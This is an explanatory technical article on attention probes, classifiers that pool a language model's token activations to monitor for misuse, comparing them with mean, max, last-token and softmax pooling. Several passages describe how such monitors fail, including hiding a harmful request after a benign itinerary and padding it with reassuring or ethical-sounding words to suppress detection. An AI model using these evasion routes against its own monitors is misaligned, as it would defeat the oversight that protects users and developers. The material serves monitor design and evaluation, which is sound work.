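# Attention probes: learned query and value pooling over a language model's token activations

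## What is an activation probe, and why must it pool tokens?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes some of the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text and turns them into one score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Developers use probes mostly for monitoring. The model has to compute these numbers anyway to answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their experiments informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. An attention probe is an activation probe that also learns how much weight to give each piece of the text.

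### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model can process a text, a program splits it into tokens. A short common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. The tokens then pass through a stack of identically structured layers. Each layer produces a new list of d numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer and written x_j for token j. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) gives d as several thousand for a typical model and says that some models have 30 layers or fewer, while others have 80 or more. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and d = 8,192.

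Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention lets information flow between tokens. In models that generate text, x_j depends only on token j and the tokens before it, so it describes the token in its context so far. The word "bank" gets one activation after "river" and another after "savings", but in "the bank of the river", the word "river" doesn't affect the activation at "bank" because it comes later.

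### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the basic probe for networks that classify images. They gave each layer its own linear classifier and left the network unchanged, comparing the probe to a thermometer, which takes a reading without disturbing what it measures. In the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out pictures fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself does, so the error falls because the network rearranges that information, layer by layer, into a form that a linear classifier can use.

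That is also why the choice of layer matters in a language model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B on held-out parts of their training data and chose layer 31 of 80. Kramár and colleagues also use a middle layer. Hazenoot and colleagues train a separate probe on nearly every layer and combine the results with a second classifier.

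The probe consists of a learned vector v, with d entries like the activation, and a single number b. The dot product v·x multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. A sigmoid then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(v·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. If p is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text.

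To find v and b, researchers collect texts with known labels (1 for positive, 0 for negative), run the model over them and store the activations. An optimiser then adjusts v and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a positive text and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. On a positive text, the loss is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01. The model stays frozen, so its behaviour does not change. With one fixed vector per text, the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the optimiser cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

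### Measuring a probe

A probe's false positive rate is the share of negative texts it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of positive texts it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted mix of the two rates, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary, harmless use.

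AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a probe's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can hide a low detection rate when few false positives are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues looked for "high-stakes" conversations, where a bad answer could do substantial harm, and reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on outside data. Yet with the false positive rate held at 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million requests, a monitor with those rates would catch 43 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained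 probes to spot prompts about biological weapons. For this reason, they use a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

A probe's good results on data like its training data don't reliably predict how it will perform in deployment if the texts there are different. This difference between training data and deployment data is called a distribution shift. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes under such a shift by training them on conversations generated by GPT-4o and evaluating them on outside datasets that included medical records and real user dialogues. Kramár and colleagues had trouble with a shift in length, from short training prompts to very long ones.

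A trained probe can also depend on its seed, the number that fixes the random values training starts from. In a convex problem the seed should hardly matter, since every run that goes on long enough ends at the same lowest loss. More elaborate probes lose that guarantee, so different seeds give different probes. McKenzie and colleagues trained each of their probes three times to see how much the results varied. Kramár and colleagues found enough variation, especially in non-linear probes, that they train many and keep one that does well on validation data.

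### One label, many activations

The linear probe needs one vector per text, but a language model produces one per token. The longest conversations that McKenzie and colleagues processed run to about 4,000 tokens, which comes to some 33 million numbers at a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Each conversation has only one label, high-stakes or not, and nobody has marked which tokens justify it. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of how to detect answers that a model has made up, the labels also apply only to whole responses.

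Concatenating the activations of a 12-token text would give a vector of 98,304 entries, and a 13-token text would give a longer one, so no single v could fit both. Adding a word at the start would also shift every later activation to a different position in the vector. The probe needs a rule, called pooling, that produces one fixed-size result for any number of tokens.

A pooling rule can combine the token activations x_j or their scores u_j = v·x_j. For the mean, both give the same result, because the dot product of v with the average activation is the average of the u_j. Training a mean probe is therefore still the convex problem with one vector per text, and so is training a probe on the last token.

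When pooling takes the maximum, it matters a good deal whether pooling or scoring comes first. Hazenoot and colleagues pool first, taking the highest value of each of the d entries separately, which can produce a vector that no token in the text ever had. McKenzie and colleagues score each token first and keep the highest score, which is what "max probe" means in most work on monitoring. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* found that taking the maximum over raw activations did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve settings. When a small neural network transformed each token's activation first, the maximum did better than the mean in all twelve.

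### Five fixed rules, and one sentence

In an invented example, a probe meant to flag emergencies is applied to the sentence "Grandpa collapsed, but the soup was lovely and the kids had seconds." Each of the twelve words is one token. The word "collapsed" scores +6 and every other word scores −1, with b = 0 and a threshold of 0.5. The five common pooling rules give conflicting results for this sentence.

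| Rule | Score for the whole text | Result here | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (u_1 + … + u_n)/n | −0.42 | 0.40 |
| Max | max(u_1, …, u_n) | 6 | 0.998 |
| Last token | u_n | −1 | 0.27 |
| Max of rolling means (window w = 3) | highest value of (u_i + … + u_(i+w−1))/w over all starting points i | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| Max of an exponential moving average (α = 0.5) | highest e_j, where e_0 = 0 and e_j = α·u_j + (1 − α)·e_(j−1) | 2.75 | 0.94 |

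In the Grandpa sentence, the mean dilutes the one word that matters with eleven uninformative ones. Replacing an uninformative word with "collapsed" raises the mean by 7/n, where n is the number of tokens. That is 0.58 in this sentence but only 0.006 in a text of 1,200 tokens. The mean suits a signal that is spread over the text, such as a hostile tone or a recurring subject, and is the natural choice for measuring how much of something a text contains. Hazenoot and colleagues constructed ten-sentence paragraphs in which between zero and ten sentences dealt with a given theme, and a mean-pooled probe's score rose closely with the count (rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.93).

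Max pooling detects the emergency in the Grandpa sentence, and it suits signals held in a few words. But it can fail on "Soufflé collapsed, but the soup was lovely and the kids had seconds." A well-trained v might tell the two sentences apart, because the activation at "collapsed" already reflects the word before it. But if "collapsed" nearly always referred to people in the training texts, and so scores +6 here too, the max probe assigns an emergency a probability of p = 0.998, and adding harmless text cannot lower it. Mean pooling gets this sentence right, but only because it averages the high score with the low ones around it, which is also why it missed the emergency in the Grandpa sentence.

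Longer texts are a problem for the maximum too, because each extra token adds another chance of a stray high score. If one in a thousand harmless tokens scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% for a harmless text of 12 tokens and about 63% for one of 1,000 tokens.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the final position is the only one that can draw on every token. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses the last-token rule for this reason, and the rule suits cases where the model has gathered the relevant information by the end. The −1 in the table is therefore a little unfair, because the activation at "seconds" could well carry some trace of the collapse. Still, the activation may not keep the relevant fact, since the model's task at that position is to predict the next token. Cunningham and colleagues address this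 by adding a suffix that asks whether the prompt contains harmful biological information. They take the activation at the end of that suffix, where the answer should be forming.

The two remaining rules respond to a stretch of high-scoring text instead of a single high-scoring token. Max of rolling means suits a signal about as long as its window, such as a telling sentence; McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. The moving average has no fixed window, and it gives earlier tokens gradually less weight. With α = 0.5, the current token has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth, so only the last few tokens have much effect.

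Cunningham and colleagues proposed the moving-average rule because the mean did badly on long inputs. They applied the sigmoid to each token's score before averaging, whereas Kramár and colleagues give the formula with raw scores, as in the table. With the sigmoid, no token can add more than 0.5 to the running average, and Grandpa's sentence peaks at 0.57, barely over the threshold. With raw scores, one extreme token can determine the result for the whole text.

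In both versions, v comes from training an ordinary mean probe, and the moving average is used only at inference. Changing the pooling rule after training can make a probe worse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied vectors fitted on last-token activations to every token and kept the maximum, and AUROC dropped in all six cases. Activations at other positions can have a different mean and spread, so a vector fitted at the end of a text may not work well in the middle. A mean probe's vector is trained on activations from every position, which may be why changing the rule does less harm there.

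All five rules fix in advance how to weight the tokens. An attention probe learns the weights from labelled texts instead, but it can still make both errors described above. McKenzie and colleagues tested their attention probe on hand-written prompts. It classified a question as high-stakes when the user mentioned going out through the emergency exit doors to fetch a food delivery, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A harmful request could also score lower inside a harmless one, as when a request for instructions on harassing people in the street followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

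## How does an attention probe compute its score?

An attention probe has two learned vectors of d entries each, where a linear probe has one. The dot product of the value vector v with each token's activation x_j is the token's value score, u_j = v·x_j, computed as in a linear probe. The dot product of the query vector q with the same activation is the token's query score, s_j = q·x_j, which sets how much the token counts. Because q and v are separate, a token can have a high value score and little weight, or a lot of weight and a negative value score.

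A function called softmax turns the query scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each query score and divides by the total:

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The weights are positive and sum to one, however long the text is. The probe multiplies each value score by its weight, adds up the products, adds a bias b and applies the sigmoid:

p = σ(a_1·u_1 + … + a_n·u_n + b)

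McKenzie and colleagues write the weighted sum as softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀAθ_v, where A is a matrix with one activation per row, θ_q is q and θ_v is v. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the same formula, which has no bias. Kramár and colleagues include a bias in theirs.

### Four tokens, worked through

Suppose that a probe for emergencies meets the invented sentence "Grandpa collapsed laughing again", with one token per word and b = 0.

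| Token | Value score u_j | Query score s_j | e^(s_j) | Weight a_j | a_j·u_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandpa | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.096 | −0.096 |
| collapsed | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.385 |
| laughing | −1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.711 | −0.711 |
| again | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.096 | −0.096 |
| Total | | | 10.39 | 1 | −0.52 |

The sigmoid of −0.52 is 0.37, so with a threshold of 0.5 the probe does not flag the sentence. "Collapsed" has the only positive value score, but "laughing" has more than seven times its weight. Weighting "laughing" heavily is sensible because its activation can also reflect the word before it. If the query score of 2 belonged to "collapsed" instead, the same four value scores would give a sum of 2.56 and p = 0.93.

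The weights depend only on the differences between query scores. Adding 10 to all four scores would multiply every exponential and their total by the same factor, so the query needs no bias. A gap of 2 between two scores makes one weight e² ≈ 7.4 times the other. Scaling q scales these gaps, so the length of q controls how much the weights concentrate on a few tokens. Doubling q in this example widens the gap to 4, which gives "laughing" 95% of the weight and lowers the sum to −0.91. A query vector of zeros gives every token the same weight, which turns the attention probe into a mean probe, with a sum of 0.25 here.

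The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest value scores. For this sentence, that means between −1 and 4, whatever the query scores are.

The n tokens can be only part of the text. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) pools only the tokens of the model's reply. *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pools every text and image token of a question about a picture to predict whether a small model will answer it correctly or should pass it to a larger one. In both cases the softmax runs over only the chosen tokens, so leaving some out raises the weights of the rest.

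### Pooling first or scoring first

Many papers describe the computation in a different order. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a query vector scores each token, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a linear classifier then takes the weighted average of the activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) likewise separates a pooling function from a "readout", which is typically linear. That sounds like a gate followed by a classifier, with no value score for any single token. But the order makes no difference, just as it makes none for the mean:

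v·(a_1·x_1 + … + a_n·x_n) = a_1·(v·x_1) + … + a_n·(v·x_n) = a_1·u_1 + … + a_n·u_n

The two descriptions therefore give the same number for every text, and the linear classifier's weight vector is v. Anyone with a pool-first probe can compute its value score for each token without retraining it.

Researchers can also use v without the query q. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tests probes for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it generates text to change its behaviour. For the attention probe, that direction is v, the classifier's weight vector, averaged over three training runs with different seeds.

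The equality holds only if everything between the pooling and the final sum is linear. The sigmoid doesn't affect it because it comes last in both orders, but a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can break it. In the four-token example, applying a ReLU to the pooled result turns −0.52 into 0. Applying it to each value score before pooling leaves only the 4 at "collapsed", so the weighted sum is 0.096 × 4 ≈ 0.385.

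Zeng and colleagues' probe seems to be a case of this. Their classifier for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes text and images, has 0.96 million parameters, while a linear one would need a few thousand, and they call an enlarged version a "widened MLP" (a small neural network). When a network like that takes the average as input, a token has no value score of its own, because its effect on the result depends on what the other tokens have contributed to the average.

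Any average, weighted or not, also loses some information. It does not show whether two entries of the activation tend to rise and fall together across a text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* therefore tests a third kind of pooling, which keeps the covariances between entries.

### What is different from attention inside a transformer

The language model's own layers use the same softmax, but with many more queries. A transformer layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's activation, using learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on the dot product of i's query with j's key. A text of n tokens has up to n² of these scores, and the layer computes a new vector for every token.

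An attention probe has one query for all texts, so it needs only n query scores per head and produces one number. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes this in a blog post as cross-attention with one learned query token. The weights vary from text to text because the activations do. Each query score depends on a single activation, so the probe cannot compare "laughing" with "collapsed" to determine whether they belong together. The language model must already have done that and encoded the result in x_j.

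The query could depend on the input. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares attention-based probes for image models, and one of them, SimPool, computes its query from the image's average activation. This adds one matrix for the query and another for the keys.

With a fixed query, the key matrix is unnecessary. Suppose that a probe had a learned query q′ and a key matrix W_K. Its query scores would be

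q′·(W_K x_j) = (W_Kᵀ q′)·x_j = q·x_j, where q = W_Kᵀ q′

W_Kᵀ is the transpose of W_K. After training, q′ and W_K are fixed, so W_Kᵀq′ is a single fixed vector with d entries. Training q directly can therefore produce any scoring rule that training q′ and W_K could. The same step makes a value matrix unnecessary, since w·(W_V x_j) = (W_Vᵀ w)·x_j for any output vector w. Inside a transformer, the query changes with every token, so a single fixed vector cannot replace the queries and key matrix.

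For an activation of 8,192 entries, as in Llama-3.3-70B, a full-size key matrix has about 67 million parameters, while q has 8,192. A transformer with several heads usually gives each head a short query and uses the key matrix to connect it to the whole activation. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* explains that if a designer removes the key matrix but keeps the short queries, each of eight heads can use only its own eighth of the activation's entries. Accuracy dropped noticeably in the study's experiments when this was done. Giving every head a full-length query avoids the problem and needs only d parameters per head. The language-model probes with several heads use this design.

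Transformers also divide their scores by a constant to keep the softmax from putting nearly all the weight on one token. Zeng and colleagues likewise divide q·x_j by √d. This can affect training, but it doesn't expand the set of probes that can be learned, because an unscaled probe could use q/√d as its query.

### More heads, more classes, positions and a shared network

A head is one query-value pair. A probe with H heads computes H weighted sums, each with its own weights, and adds them before applying the bias and the sigmoid. Suppose the four-token probe had a second head with the same value scores but query scores of (0, 2, 0, 0). The second head would give 2.56 and the first −0.52, so the total would be 2.04 and p would be 0.88.

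Using several heads helps because each has its own set of weights. With a single head, more weight on the name of a dangerous chemical means less on the request for instructions three paragraphs later. With two heads, each can put most of its weight on one of them. Two heads with identical queries have identical weights, so a single head with value v_1 + v_2 would give the same score. EleutherAI, which extended the probe from one head to several, found that probes with eight heads were usually more accurate than probes with one.

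For a question with C possible answers, such as which topic a news story covers, each head has one query and C value vectors. Each token has C value scores per head but only one weight, which is used for all the answers. The probe computes one total for each answer.

The basic probe also takes no direct account of word order. If someone shuffled the activations, the sum would be exactly the same. The activations themselves carry some information about position, but EleutherAI's version adds it explicitly:

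s_j = q·x_j + m·j

Each head has a learned number m that raises or lowers the query score steadily along the text. Each step to the right multiplies a token's weight by e^m. With m = 0.01 and activations that score alike, the last of 12 tokens has about 12% more weight than the first, but a token 1,000 places after another has about 22,000 times its weight. A slope that has little effect in a short message can therefore determine the probe's output on a long document. As m grows without limit, all the weight goes to the final token, so the last-token probe is a limiting case of this version. The mean probe is the case where q and m are both zero.

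Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind change the input instead. The same small neural network turns each token's x_j into a new vector y_j with d′ entries, and each head computes its query and value scores from y_j. Everything after the network is still linear, so the result is the same whether the probe then pools or scores first.

Without the ReLUs between its layers, the network would add nothing, because it would be one large matrix that q and v could absorb, just as q absorbs the key matrix. The ReLUs let a value score respond to combinations of directions in the activation. For example, one direction might stand for malware and another for a request to write code. A linear value score that is zero for each alone must also be zero for the two together, but a network with a ReLU can give zero for each alone and a high score when both are present.

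The table gives each design's parameter count, with numerical examples for d = 8,192. The last row assumes a network with two layers of width w = 100, chosen here only for illustration.

| Design | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a fixed pooling rule | d + 1 | 8,193 |
| Attention probe, one head | 2d + 1 | 16,385 |
| H heads | 2dH + 1 | 131,073 (H = 8) |
| H heads with position bias | 2dH + H + 1 | 131,081 (H = 8) |
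| H heads, C classes | dH(1 + C) + C | 327,684 (H = 8, C = 4) |
| Shared network, then H heads | dw + w² + 2wH + 1 | 830,801 (H = 8, w = 100) |

The position bias adds almost no parameters. The network adds more, but it reduces the number needed for each further head, because q and v now need only as many entries as the network's output. In this example, a ninth head would add 200 parameters instead of 16,384. A smaller input also reduces the parameter count. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* replaces each activation with its angular distances from 600 reference activations, so that a probe trained on one model can work on another. With 600 numbers per token, a single-head probe needs about 1,200 parameters.

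Some probes called "attention probes" don't fit the table. For example, *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one with 16 heads and an embedding of 2,048 dimensions to check whether an item in a model's answer is unsupported. Because the name covers different designs, readers can check a paper's formula to see what its probe computes.

### Where the idea comes from

Papers on language models, including those by McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues, usually credit the attention probe to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). EleutherAI calls it the earliest appearance they know of. The attention probe had a minor role in that study, which was about sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. An earlier report had found that probes on such features did slightly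 better than probes on the activations themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this might be because the probes on activations were weak.

When both kinds of probe used only the last token, probes on the sparse features beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the sparse-feature probes could take the maximum of each feature over all tokens, while the ordinary probes still used only the last token, they won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary side could use either an attention probe or the last-token probe, chosen separately for each dataset. More than half of the sparse features' apparent gain therefore came from comparing probes that used every token with probes that used only the last one.

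Fourteen months earlier, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had applied the same formula to Llama-2-13B in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, calling it an "attention-pooling probe". They wanted to find words in the model's reply that the source material did not support, in news summaries, conversations and restaurant descriptions. Their probe has the same learned query, softmax and linear output, but it pools only the reply tokens written so far and gives a new score at every token. Human annotators had marked the unsupported words, so the probes had a label for each token, not just one for the whole text.

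Before that, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, used the same weighting on neural networks for speech. They trained linear classifiers to tell which phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, occur in a recording, and compared mean pooling with learned softmax weights. All the phonemes shared one set of weights, as the classes do in the multi-class probe. In a footnote, they point out that several speech models already had a similar built-in mechanism for combining the activations of their last layer. They made it part of the probe used to examine a finished model.

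Built-in pooling of this kind goes back at least to *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin and colleagues, 2017), which turns a sentence of any length into a fixed-size embedding. It takes weighted sums of the states of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, and uses several sets of weights, called "hops", which correspond to heads. *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning* (2021), which reuses the method, gives the weights as softmax(W_s2 tanh(W_s1 Hᵀ)), where H holds the states. The two matrices can't be combined into a single query vector because the tanh, which maps numbers smoothly into the range from −1 to 1, is applied between them. In this respect the 2017 weights resemble those of Kramár and colleagues more than those of the plain attention probe. However, the 2017 method sums the original states, whereas Kramár and colleagues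 compute both the weights and the value scores from their network's output.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling applied a similar rule in 2018 to multiple-instance learning, where one label covers a whole bag of items, such as the patches of a microscope image, much as a monitoring probe's training label covers a whole conversation. Tenney and colleagues came closer to today's probes in 2019 with edge probing, which tests what a frozen language model represents about grammar and meaning. They used learned weights to pool the activations within a phrase, then passed the result to a small neural network. Because that network is non-linear, an edge probe cannot be rewritten as a weighted sum of value scores.

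## How does it differ from softmax-weighted and fixed pooling?

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a softmax probe, which falls between the attention probe and the fixed pooling rules. Its weights vary from text to text, but it computes them from the same vector v that it uses for the value scores.

### The softmax probe and its temperature

A softmax probe divides the value scores u_j by a temperature φ, a positive number that the researcher chooses before training, and applies a softmax:

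w_j = e^(u_j/φ) / (e^(u_1/φ) + … + e^(u_n/φ))

score = w_1·u_1 + … + w_n·u_n

A bias and a sigmoid can follow, as in the other probes. McKenzie and colleagues set φ to 5 and believed they were the first to use the rule in activation probing. Sound recognition research had used similar rules earlier. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) includes two of them, for finding sounds in recordings that have only one label each.

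The temperature φ sets how much more weight high-scoring words get. In "Grandpa collapsed laughing again", the value scores are −1, 4, −1 and −1, so "collapsed" scores 5 more than each of the other words and gets e^(5/φ) times as much weight.

| Temperature φ | Weight of "collapsed" | Score for the text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.01 |
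| 1 | 0.98 | 3.90 |

When the temperature φ is very high, every u_j/φ is close to zero, so the weights are nearly equal and the score approaches the mean, 0.25. As φ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token and the score approaches the maximum, 4. In a blog post on their study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues describe the rule as interpolating between the mean and the maximum.

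The score never drops on the way from the mean to the maximum. If S is the score and β = 1/φ, then

dS/dβ = w_1·(u_1 − S)² + … + w_n·(u_n − S)²

This is the weighted variance of the token scores, which cannot be negative. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the score of every text whose token scores are not all equal.

The effect of a temperature depends on the size of the value scores. Doubling v doubles every u_j, but it also concentrates the weights as much as halving φ would. At φ = 5, this raises the four-token score from 1.38 to 5.11, much more than double. Training often lengthens v to make predictions more confident, which in a softmax probe also moves the pooling towards the maximum. In an attention probe, the length of q alone controls the concentration, so doubling v while q stays the same exactly doubles the score, from −0.52 to −1.04.

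The temperature φ matters when comparing papers. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) defines the softmax probe without a temperature, which amounts to φ = 1. Replacing v with v/5 in this probe would give the same token weights as a probe at φ = 5, but its scores would be five times smaller and its probabilities less confident, so training would usually produce a different v.

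*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* uses the same name for a different pooling rule. It computes softmax weights from the activations themselves and pools before fitting a linear probe, so v does not affect the weights.

### Which rules an attention probe contains

Setting q = v/φ makes every query score s_j equal to u_j/φ. The attention weights then equal the softmax probe's weights, so every softmax probe is also an attention probe. Setting q = c·v and letting c grow without limit gives the maximum, just as lowering the temperature to zero does. No finite c reaches the maximum, but at c = 2 the four-token score is already 3.999.

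The family also includes mean pooling, when q = 0, and last-token pooling, in the limit as the slope m of EleutherAI's position bias goes to infinity. Without that bias, an attention probe can approximate last-token pooling only if the last token can be identified from the activations.

The table applies each rule to the four-token sentence, with the same value scores throughout and b = 0.

| Rule | Attention probe that reproduces it | Score | After the sigmoid |
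|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | q = 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | q = v/5 | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | q = c·v, as c grows without limit | 4 | 0.98 |
| Last token | q = 0, as m grows without limit | −1 | 0.27 |
| Max of rolling means (window of 2) | None | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Max of an exponential moving average (α = 0.5) | None | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| Attention, query scores 0, 0, 2, 0 | q separate from v | −0.52 | 0.37 |

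Grandpa is laughing, so the sentence should not count as an emergency. With a threshold of 0.5, only the last-token and attention probes classify it correctly, and the last-token probe does so because the sentence happens to end in a word that scores −1. Using one v for every rule isolates the effect of pooling, but it puts the other rules at a slight disadvantage. In practice each probe would learn its own v, and a mean probe could learn a much lower value score for "laughing".

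The max of rolling means is outside the family because it depends on which tokens are next to each other. With a window of two, value scores of 4, 4, 0, 0 give 4, while 4, 0, 4, 0 give 2. An attention probe without a position bias gives both orders the same score. Adding a position bias cannot fix this, because the rolling rule treats a pair of tokens the same wherever it occurs, while any nonzero m favours one end of the text. The moving average depends on order in a similar way.

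Kramár and colleagues combine the two ideas in a probe for long inputs. It takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, ten tokens wide by default, and keeps the highest result. Window width changes the result even in the four-token sentence. With two-token windows, one window is "Grandpa collapsed", which leaves out "laughing", so the score is 1.5 and the probe raises a false alarm. With three-token windows, both windows contain "laughing" and the score is −0.47.

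### Why a softmax probe never scores below the mean

Suppose that j and k are any two tokens in a text. In a softmax probe with a positive temperature, the token with the higher score also has the higher weight, so

(u_j − u_k)·(w_j − w_k) ≥ 0

This holds for all n² ordered pairs, so the sum over all of them cannot be negative either. Multiplying out that sum, and using the fact that the weights add up to one, gives

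2n·(S − ū) ≥ 0

where S is the softmax probe's score and ū is the mean of the token scores. Therefore S ≥ ū, and the two are equal only if every token has the same score. The bias b doesn't change this, since it adds the same number to both sides.

The proof requires only that the exponential increases, so it covers any rule whose weights rise with the scores. For example, one of the rules in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* uses each frame's probability as its own weight. Reversing the sign of the temperature puts the pooled score between the minimum and the mean instead. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) introduced auto-pool, a learned family that covers the whole range from minimum through mean to maximum. Each setting still makes the weights either rise or fall with the scores across the entire text.

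An attention probe has no such restriction. Its distance from the mean is

(a_1 − 1/n)·u_1 + … + (a_n − 1/n)·u_n

which is positive when the extra weight goes to high-scoring tokens and negative when it goes to low-scoring ones. In the four-token sentence, "laughing" has a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.25 and a value score of −1. That puts the result 0.77 below the mean.

A softmax probe does not get the same effect from giving "laughing" a strongly negative value score. If the word's score falls from −1 to −8 while the others stay the same, the mean falls from 0.25 to −1.5 and the attention probe's score falls from −0.52 to −5.50. The softmax probe's score at φ = 5 rises slightly, from 1.38 to 1.39.

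This happens because a lower score also means a lower weight. Raising token j's score u_j slightly changes the text's score S at a rate of w_j·(1 + (u_j − S)/φ), which is negative when u_j is more than φ below S. Past that point, making the token more negative raises the text's score, because the token loses weight faster than its score falls. In the example sentence, the text's score reaches its minimum of 1.27 when "laughing" scores about −3.7. As the word's score falls further, the text's score rises towards 1.88, the score it would have without the word.

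The softmax probe could still lower the value score of "collapsed", but the activation at that token cannot reflect the laughter that comes later. The activation is the same as in "Grandpa collapsed, call an ambulance", so lowering its score would also weaken the response to the real emergency. With an attention probe, a high query score at "laughing" takes weight away from "collapsed" without changing the score of "collapsed" in other texts.

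McKenzie and colleagues give an example of this from a trained probe. In a text about a jammer, the word "jammer" had a high value score, but the probe put its largest attention weights on "research" and "purposes", which had lower value scores. The probe classified the text as low-stakes.

The same mechanism can also cause misses. McKenzie and colleagues found that ethical-sounding language could keep the probe from firing on an unethical request, such as one advocating "responsible money laundering". An attacker can exploit a monitor that lets some words discount others by adding reassuring words to a dangerous request. A softmax probe is less exposed to this, although extra harmless text can still lower its score by taking some of the attention weight.

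*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) raises a related objection based on multiple-instance learning, which usually assumes that a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. Taking the maximum implements this assumption directly. Attention weights are not constrained to follow it, which the paper warns can lead to degenerate solutions. When the task is to detect emergencies, the assumption is too strong for single words, because a word like "collapsed" can suggest an emergency where there is none, as in "collapsed laughing". The assumption is about right for a document that contains one paragraph of instructions for a weapon, so attention's freedom to discount a positive passage is a drawback there.

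### A better fit in training, with no promise for new data

Every mean probe is also an attention probe, so the lowest achievable training loss is no higher for attention probes than for mean probes. The same is true of softmax probes at every temperature. An attention probe can also approximate max pooling as closely as needed, and last-token pooling if it has a position bias.

This guarantee applies to the best possible probe, which an optimiser may not find. Training q and v together is not a convex problem, so a run can end at a worse solution than a well-trained mean probe. A penalty on large parameters can also weaken the guarantee, because closely approximating the maximum requires a q with a very large norm.

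None of this carries over to texts outside the training set. Suppose every training text with the word "laughing" was a false alarm, and training produced a q that gives the word a query score of 2 in any context. If the value scores in the new text "Grandpa collapsed, nobody laughing" are again 4 for "collapsed" and −1 for each other word, the attention probe gives −0.52 and misses a real emergency. A mean probe with the same v gives 0.25 and flags it. The extra vector q lowered the training loss by fitting a pattern that held only in the training texts.

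Last-token pooling is a limiting case of attention pooling, but that doesn't guarantee that attention probes will perform better. On one group of datasets, EleutherAI found that attention probes with eight heads were not clearly better than last-token probes. EleutherAI trained the two kinds of probe with different optimisers, so the result could reflect incomplete training as well as overfitting.

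### Weighting the loss instead of the score

Softmax weights can also be used to train a probe without being part of the finished probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains a linear probe to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe must be able to stop a reply while the model is still writing it, so it needs a score at every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges between a user and the model.

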